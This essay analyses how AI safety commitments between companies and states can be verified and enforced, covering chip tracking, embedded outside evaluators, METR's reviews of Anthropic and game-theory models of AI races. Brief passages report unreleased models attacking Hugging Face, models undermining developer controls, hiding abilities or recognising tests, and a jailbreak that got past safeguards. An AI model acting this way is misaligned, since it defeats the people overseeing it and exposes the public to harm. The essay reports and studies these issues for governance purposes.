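Chips are the easiest part of AI development to find, because only a narrow supply chain produces the advanced ones and large numbers of them need a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there, if governments let them in. Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location remotely from how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake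 the answers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. To show that it was obeying a limit on large training runs, a data centre's operator could record how it used its chips and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors would repeat some of the recorded work to see whether the results matched. They would need a computing facility that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

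One alternative is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but very slow external ones, so that it could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. Without such limits, a state might split a forbidden run among many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. More efficient training methods would also leave it less computing to hide. Scher and Thiergart conclude that this kind of promise is difficult to verify.

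Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
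- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If the methods are independent, they provide the second and third flags that turn a suspicion into good evidence. The first three need much more research, and a determined state could probably evade them today. The last three are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

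The methods also differ in who receives the evidence. Both sides could inspect and approve a device that monitors data traffic, so its readings could warn both of a possible violation. A government can collect intelligence without the other side's permission, but only that government receives the warning, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to verify.

Much of the hardware still doesn't exist. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that American agencies and companies set up a consortium to build prototypes, testing facilities and a first fully verifiable data centre. It also wanted intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing.

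Safety tests raise a different problem, because a developer can publish excellent results for one model and release another. An inspector has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and the developer has to be sure that the inspector won't copy it. Secure areas on some chips could help by running only code that both sides have approved and revealing only the result, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a well-resourced state. Even an authentic test may not measure the danger it is meant to, and Baker and colleagues likewise warn that compliance with a technical rule doesn't guarantee safety.

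The hardest thing to observe is how a company uses a model before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which unreleased OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deception and now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. An outsider who has only the finished model can't test those procedures. The methods in Baker and colleagues' report might not help either, because they are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

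| Promise | What a rival can see | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, or hire an auditor by a certain date | The document or the announcement | Easy |
| Keep chips in declared data centres | The chips, if inspectors can enter | Fairly easy with access, apart from smuggled chips |
| Stay below a limit on training | Records of chip use, which inspectors can test by repeating some of the work | Hard |
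| Test a model before release | The published results, but not whether they belong to the released model | Hard without access |
| Monitor or restrict a model's use inside the company | Very little unless somebody inside reports it | Nearly impossible from outside |

The promises that are easiest to check tend to be about paperwork, but some of the most serious risks arise in areas that rivals can least observe, such as internal use. The Green and Porter scheme could not protect a promise about internal use if outsiders noticed only one breach in five and also raised false alarms in 10 per cent of rounds.

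One way to reduce doubt is to make breaches easier to observe. Baker and colleagues point out that a party that refuses to cooperate with inspectors could be presumed to have something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. A rival would know that inspectors had been kept out of a data centre, even if it never learned what happened inside.

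### Evaluators inside the companies

The most direct way to observe a company's internal conduct is to give outsiders access to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and called this access "the key step" for making promises about the pace of development verifiable. He committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other companies followed.

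On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access and would publish its assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

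OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements on narrower terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining among other things whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

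*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which at least lets rivals see what evidence is missing.

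OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. But Altman had made a stronger pledge on 12 September, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements do not meet that pledge, though he hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. So even with the terms public, a rival that wanted to accuse OpenAI of a breach would find it hard to say whether the company has broken Altman's pledge or only not finished carrying it out.

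Embedded evaluators could supply the shared signal that private intelligence can't, but only if they are free to report bad news. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It also recommends that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Such findings would be much more useful for enforcing promises than a general verdict on whether a company acts responsibly.

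### What METR could not settle

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much can remain uncertain after outsiders have seen confidential evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. It concerned Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not yet have embedded access, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither.

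Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would probably have produced a reassuring result even if the risk were higher, the result hardly changes a rival's odds in the earlier calculation.

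Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often.

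Doubt remained even with greater access. For a second study, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. If companies had promised to stay below twice the earlier pace, the sort of limit Amodei has in mind in his essay, METR could not have told a rival whether Anthropic was keeping the promise.

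It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If crossing such a threshold makes a safeguard compulsory, an honest company and an honest evaluator can disagree about whether the safeguard is due.

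Rivals will also see less than the evaluators did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, but those developers would have to decide whether to retaliate, so they must either rely on METR's judgement or act on weaker evidence of their own. They could rely on METR more safely if companies made commitments that an evaluator can check with a yes or no, such as running a particular test before a particular model goes into use.

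## Rivals with unequal stakes

A trusted evaluator can tell a developer whether its rival broke a promise, but whether the threat of a penalty could have prevented the breach depends on what the rival stood to gain. The threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, assumed that both parties had the same payoffs. If their payoffs differ, the same threat can restrain one party but not the other.

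### One threat, two results

Suppose A has the payoffs used so far, while B gains more than A would by breaching alone and suffers less than A when both breach. Each threatens to drop its safeguards permanently if the other breaches once.

| | Breaches alone (T) | Both keep (R) | Both breach (P) | Lowest δ at which the threat deters | Value of keeping at δ = 0.8 | Value of breaching at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
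| **A** | 5 | 3 | 1 | (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 | 15 | 9 |
| **B** | 9 | 3 | 2 | (9 − 3)/(9 − 2) ≈ 0.86 | 15 | 17 |

At δ = 0.8 the threat deters A but not B. The agreement then fails, because A has no reason to keep its commitment if it expects B to breach.

A trailing developer is likely to resemble B, because skipping a month of tests might bring it level with the leader, while the leader would only extend its lead by doing the same. A state that expects unusually large economic or military gains from catching up is also likely to resemble B. A party that doubts the danger resembles B too, but because it expects little harm from a race in which nobody tests, so the prospect of mutual breach does little to deter it. Raising only T to 9 would lift A's threshold to 0.75, and raising only P to 2 would lift it to 0.67.

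Breaching is worth 2 points more to B than complying. A can offset this with a separate penalty that takes at least 2.5 points from B in the round after a breach. Alternatively, A can reward compliance. If A shares something worth 0.4 points a round with B for as long as B complies, B's reward rises to 3.4 and its threshold falls to 0.8.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers weak evidence that trailing makes people reckless. The 338 participants raced in pairs, and unsafe moves were faster but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. The researchers looked for it only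 after their planned tests had failed. One of those tests found no significant difference in behaviour when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

The response to an opponent's unsafe move was clearer. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, the odds of that player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had made an unsafe move. This is only a correlation, but anyone planning to discipline a rival by dropping a safeguard should expect the rival to do the same.

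### When a breach could be the last move

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the race will end before anyone can respond, A's discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and A does slightly better by breaching (5.9 points against 5.7). For B, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make breaching better, because it lowers B's discount factor to 0.855, just below its threshold.

This assumes that the race may end whatever anyone does. If it can end only when a breach wins it, the size of the prize matters too. Keeping the commitment is worth 3/0.05 = 60 points to A. Suppose a breach has an even chance of winning, and if it fails, both sides breach indefinitely. Breaching then brings A 5 points immediately plus, on average, 9.5 points from later rounds and half the prize. A is tempted if the prize exceeds 91 points, about one and a half times the value of permanent cooperation. For B, the threshold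 is 64 points. A harsher punishment helps less than it seems to, because the side that breaches suffers it only if the breach fails to win. Some governments might therefore consider sabotaging a rival's project before it finishes.

How serious the problem is depends on whether AI development has a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it has none, because competitors can copy each advance, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that being slightly ahead in the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task) may not let a country dominate the others. It adds that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing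 that democracies should stay ahead of China, calls the finish line a false impression.

Beliefs can cause the problem even if these arguments are right. A government convinced that its next model will settle the contest will act as if there will be no later round, and it will suspect a rival that seems equally convinced.

### When the punishment hurts the punisher

So far, mutual breach has been a poor outcome but still better than keeping a commitment alone. If joint recklessness is dangerous enough, that changes. Suppose it lowers P for both sides from 1 to −1, while a party that keeps the commitment alone still gets S = 0. The threshold falls to

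(5 − 3)/(5 − (−1)) = 1/3,

so the threat deters even quite impatient rivals, provided they believe it. But they have less reason to. Once B has breached and means to continue, A gets −1 in each round by answering in kind and 0 by yielding. If B expects A to yield, B can breach and collect 5 points every round.

The threat is weaker still when only one side takes the danger seriously. Suppose mutual breach is worth −1 to A and 2 to B. A is then reluctant to carry out its threat, and B isn't much afraid of it.

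Contrite tit-for-tat, in which B accepts one round of punishment for its breach, makes the threat more believable. A gets 5 points by punishing B, so it is willing to do so. If B also values mutual breach at −1, it would rather accept 0 for a round than fight back. This deters a breach if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for plain tit-for-tat. But B has to admit it was wrong, and A has to drop a safeguard it considers important. A separate penalty lets A keep the safeguard, and A can credibly threaten one if it loses little by imposing it.

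### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

Changing P from 1 to −1 turned a prisoner's dilemma into the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Other writers think the AI race is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The table shows what a party prefers in each game.

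| Game | If the rival keeps the commitment | If the rival breaches it | What this means for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | breach (T > R) | breach (P > S) | without a threat, both sides breach |
| Stag hunt | keep (R > T) | breach (P > S) | reassurance can replace the threat, and a false accusation can start the race |
| Chicken | breach (T > R) | keep (S > P) | retaliation in kind is hard to believe, so separate penalties matter more |

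The best argument for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma is that being first may be very valuable whatever the other side does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI, and the winner may gain markets, influence over technical standards and military power. If that advantage outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma, and finds that they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

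Great danger doesn't necessarily deter rivals, either. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails if states consider losing their sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that once the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

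Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing for it risks both war with the other great power and losing control of the system. They call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs in four steps, and they ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their size.

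| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both refrain | Both race | Refrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings several catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The last step is the weakest. Mutual restraint becomes strictly better than racing alone only at that step, partly because deterrence works. They also want very strong enforcement, perhaps with severe economic sanctions. Their stag hunt therefore depends partly on the threat of penalties and can't show that penalties are unnecessary.

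An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gets there without assuming any enforcement. Let W be the value of winning with a controllable AI, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the probability of that. Losing to a rival's controllable AI costs W. Mutual restraint is worth 0, so a country does better to refrain alongside its rival than to race alone if qD > (1 − q)W, or equivalently

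q > W/(W + D).

q has to exceed 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay infers that an agreement would not strictly need enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply, but that is a demanding condition. In this model, a country should refrain only if its confidence that the rival will refrain is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). If D is nine times W, this threshold is 100 per cent when q is 10 per cent, 63 per cent when q is 15 per cent, and 44 per cent when q is 20 per cent. So when q is just high enough to make the game a stag hunt, even a slight suspicion can restart the race. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than the essay supposes, for example if they hoped that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death.

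Chicken can't arise in the essay's model, because it makes two racers no more dangerous than one. But two rushed projects could well be more dangerous, since each hurries the other and neither has time to fix its mistakes. If q is the risk when one side races and q′ the risk when both do, the game is chicken when

(q′ − q)D > (1 − q)W > qD,

which requires q′ to be more than twice q. With D nine times W and q at 5 per cent, q′ would have to exceed about 16 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance, which is the judgement that makes yielding better than joining the race.

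In a game of chicken, a player gains an advantage by being the first to make yielding impossible. A state could announce that it will automatically drop its safeguards if its rival does, and the rival might believe the threat. If both states did this, one false alarm would commit both to an outcome that each considers worse than losing.

The two sides may be in different games. If D is again nine times W, a government that puts q at 20 per cent is in a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 2 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance might keep the first government to an agreement, but the second needs either a penalty or a good reason to raise its estimate of q.

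### Leaders and laggards

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest c − s wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

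Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so this is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.2, it can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but it has a 60 per cent chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance if enmity is 1. A larger lead and less hostility both help.

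Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In a model with two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50 per cent when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 per cent when everybody knows both. Verification could therefore increase the risk if it reveals capabilities, which suggests that inspectors should report whether a rival kept its promise without revealing how close it is to winning. But the result depends on the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states may give up if they learn they are far behind, and may take more risk if they overestimate a rival. They find that public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

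The danger a laggard poses can rise and then fall as it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to use it. Using it early can win the contest or cause a disaster that harms both. A laggard with little chance of winning waits, while a more capable one that strongly wants to avoid losing takes the risk. If that laggard catches up with the leader, it can get the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. The leader may also hurry, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

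The model implies that penalties that slow a rival down, such as a ban on chip sales, could increase the danger. If the rival is hostile and nearly level, a moderate penalty could leave it behind and desperate, while a much heavier one might make it give up. More hostility never reduces the risk in the model, so a penalty that makes its target more hostile can do harm even if it works. However, the players respond only to their current positions and can't punish past conduct. Stafford and colleagues caution against manipulating the gap between rivals and suggest that reducing hostility may be better.

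Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two unequal states either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the size of the lead and the cost of losing control, they find four situations:

- both states pause
- both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level
- both would pause if they trusted each other
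- the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it

Retaliation in kind is useless in the last case, because the leader pauses when it judges racing too dangerous, and the laggard's breach doesn't make racing any safer. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is possible only under limited conditions at present, though growing concern about losing control could widen them.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that the leader share some discoveries in exchange for the laggard staying out of the most dangerous research. Money works less well, because a laggard can take a lump sum and race anyway, and a leader that pays in instalments will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, so each side can punish the other. When winning is very valuable, the bargain works only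 if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

### Whether democracies should keep a lead

Anthropic argues for a much larger gap. Its paper urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from using American models' outputs to copy their abilities. Anthropic competes with those companies, but its reasons deserve attention. The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and repression, and more powerful systems would let it do both with fewer people. A close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States and its allies are ahead.

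The paper's evidence on safety practices is fairly strong. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If the leading model came from a developer with such weak safeguards, foreign penalties would arrive too late to prevent much of the harm.

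It is less clear whether such a lead is attainable. According to Asia Society, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three months in 2026, even as Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic estimated the gap at several months at least, and blames loopholes and copying for China's progress. Both may be partly right, since controls can slow a rival without keeping it a year behind.

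Pursuing the lead could also provoke the race it is meant to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and advises the United States not to give it a reason to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that when one country races, its opponent concludes that restraint is futile. This is a good objection to an all-out sprint, but it has less force against a leader that uses its extra months for testing, as the Armstrong model implies it should.

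A country that is a year ahead in AI can take time to check the evidence of a breach and forgive a small one, because its rival won't overtake it by skipping a month of tests. But a rival that far behind loses much of its power to punish the leader, so it has little reason to trust the leader's own promises.

Export controls meant to preserve a lead work poorly as threats. If the United States restricts chips whatever China does, the restrictions give China no reason to keep a safety commitment. To deter a breach, the United States would have to ease the restrictions while China complied and restore them after a violation. But the chips China received while complying would help it catch up.

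## Company policies that depend on what competitors do

Some AI companies' safeguards depend partly on how their rivals behave. OpenAI has published a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic's clauses require it to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals are careful or if it is well ahead of them.

Neither company has to show that a rival broke a promise. A developer that never made a safety commitment can trigger OpenAI's clause, so using the clause would not always be retaliation. The effect on the public, though, would be much the same as that of retaliation in kind.

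### OpenAI's permission to weaken its safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause in April 2025. The framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development too. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust these requirements. It would first have to

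- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has really changed
- announce the change publicly
- judge that the change would not make severe harm meaningfully more likely overall
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This policy is a more cautious version of tit-for-tat. OpenAI starts with its safeguards in place. If a rival relaxes its safeguards, OpenAI relaxes its own by a smaller amount, much like the ministry that always responds with two thirds of the harm it has suffered.

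The clause makes most sense for misuse. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's filters against the same request then protect the public much less, because anyone they stop can go to the rival. The argument is weaker if the danger is a developer losing control of its own model. OpenAI's precautions against losing control are no less useful when a rival is careless, and two poorly controlled models are more dangerous than one.

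The conditions that protect the public also make the clause a weak deterrent. A rival that skips its safeguards gains time, but OpenAI has said in advance that its response would add no meaningful risk and would leave OpenAI more careful than the rival. Under those terms, OpenAI could hardly take back much of the rival's lead. The deterrent is weaker still because OpenAI says only that it "may" respond.

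Other developers' safeguards have depended on rivals in less obvious ways. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a framework from the same month, Meta reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and Meta's requirements would be lower without the company having to invoke a clause or announce anything.

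An older promise in OpenAI's charter works in the opposite direction. OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't say which projects would qualify. The charter gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because the promise is so vague, a rival would find it hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

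### How two cautious companies could still race downwards

OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than its rival. This rules out a race to the bottom only if OpenAI can measure its rival's safeguards accurately.

In an invented example, two companies, A and B, both start with safeguards at a level of 100. Each may lower its level as long as it stays at least 2 points above its estimate of the other's. But each underestimates the other's level by 5 points, perhaps because it doesn't know about the other's unpublished safeguards.

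In the first exchange, A and B each read the other's level as 95 and lower their own to 97. Each then reads the other's 97 as 92, so both go down to 94. They lose 3 points in every exchange and reach 70 after ten, and throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one.

If e is the size of the underestimate and m is the margin, the levels fall by e − m in each exchange, as long as e is larger than m.

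| Underestimate of the rival | Required margin | Fall per exchange | Level after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first would help by reducing the error. The fall stops once the error is no larger than the margin, but if confirmation reduces the error only from 5 points to 3, the fall just slows.

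The levels fall even when the errors are unbiased. If each reading is equally likely to be 5 points too low or 5 points too high, the levels fall by 1.5 points per exchange on average, half as fast as before. They fall because a reading that is too low permits a cut, and the rule doesn't require the company to reverse that cut when a later reading is too high.

A wider margin would prevent this, but the wider it is, the less the clause helps a company that is trying to keep up. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could also stop the slide, but OpenAI would have to compare each new level with the original one instead of the last one. Otherwise, a cut of 3 points might never look like a meaningful increase in risk, although ten of them add up to 30. Publishing more about safeguards would help too. The same framework introduced Safeguards Reports, in which OpenAI explains how it designed its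 safeguards and checked that they work. A rival that reads these reports is less likely to underestimate OpenAI's safeguards.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's policy once looked much stricter. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

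Even so, the policy had an escape clause. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate.

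Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It still promises that, whatever its rivals do, its protections against chemical and biological misuse will be at least as strong as its current standard, ASL-3, which includes filters, access controls and security measures. Some stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

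Appendix A adds three promises that depend on competitors. The table follows the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
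| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable frontier models, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
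| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own equivalent at reducing the main risks, and could introduce it at similar or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, though not necessarily to delay anything |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a very high bar. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Models also qualify if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration looks likely. A July revision clarified that steady or slowing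 progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR's October study of Anthropic used a different baseline, but its plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which shows how hard it would be for a rival to know whether these promises apply yet.

They also leave a gap. If a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, Anthropic hasn't promised to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe. A single careless rival is enough to create this situation. If four rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the safety standard, the chance that all four did would be only 41 per cent. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that freedom doesn't commit it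 to pausing.

OpenAI needs confirmation of what a rival is doing before it lowers its safeguards, so it has to leave them in place when it can't tell. Anthropic has to raise its safeguards only when it has strong evidence, so uncertainty leaves it with no extra obligation. The company acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. However, Anthropic's clauses can't produce the downward slide in the invented example, because overestimating a rival's safeguards leads the company to improve its own, and underestimating them leaves its own unchanged.

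Rivals that want to rely on these promises also have to track changes to the policy. Anthropic revised it four times between February and July 2026 and has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so a rival could learn of a weaker promise on the same day Anthropic starts acting on it. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. It has also admitted small breaches. In 2024 it reported finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the testing interval to six months.

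### The argument over promising to pause alone

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

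Another problem with the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not crossed a danger threshold, since crossing one could oblige the company to adopt very expensive measures or even to pause. Without that obligation, it can more easily admit that a model is dangerous.

The trouble with the main argument is that every developer can make it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each company may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right about being more careful. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes others hurry, some of the benefit of its safety research only offsets the harm from that.

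Critics of the revision say that a promise is worth little if a company loosens it when it becomes hard to keep. A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close, because the company then has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic has kept the promise for cases where it is far ahead or its rivals are equally careful, which is when it has the least to lose.

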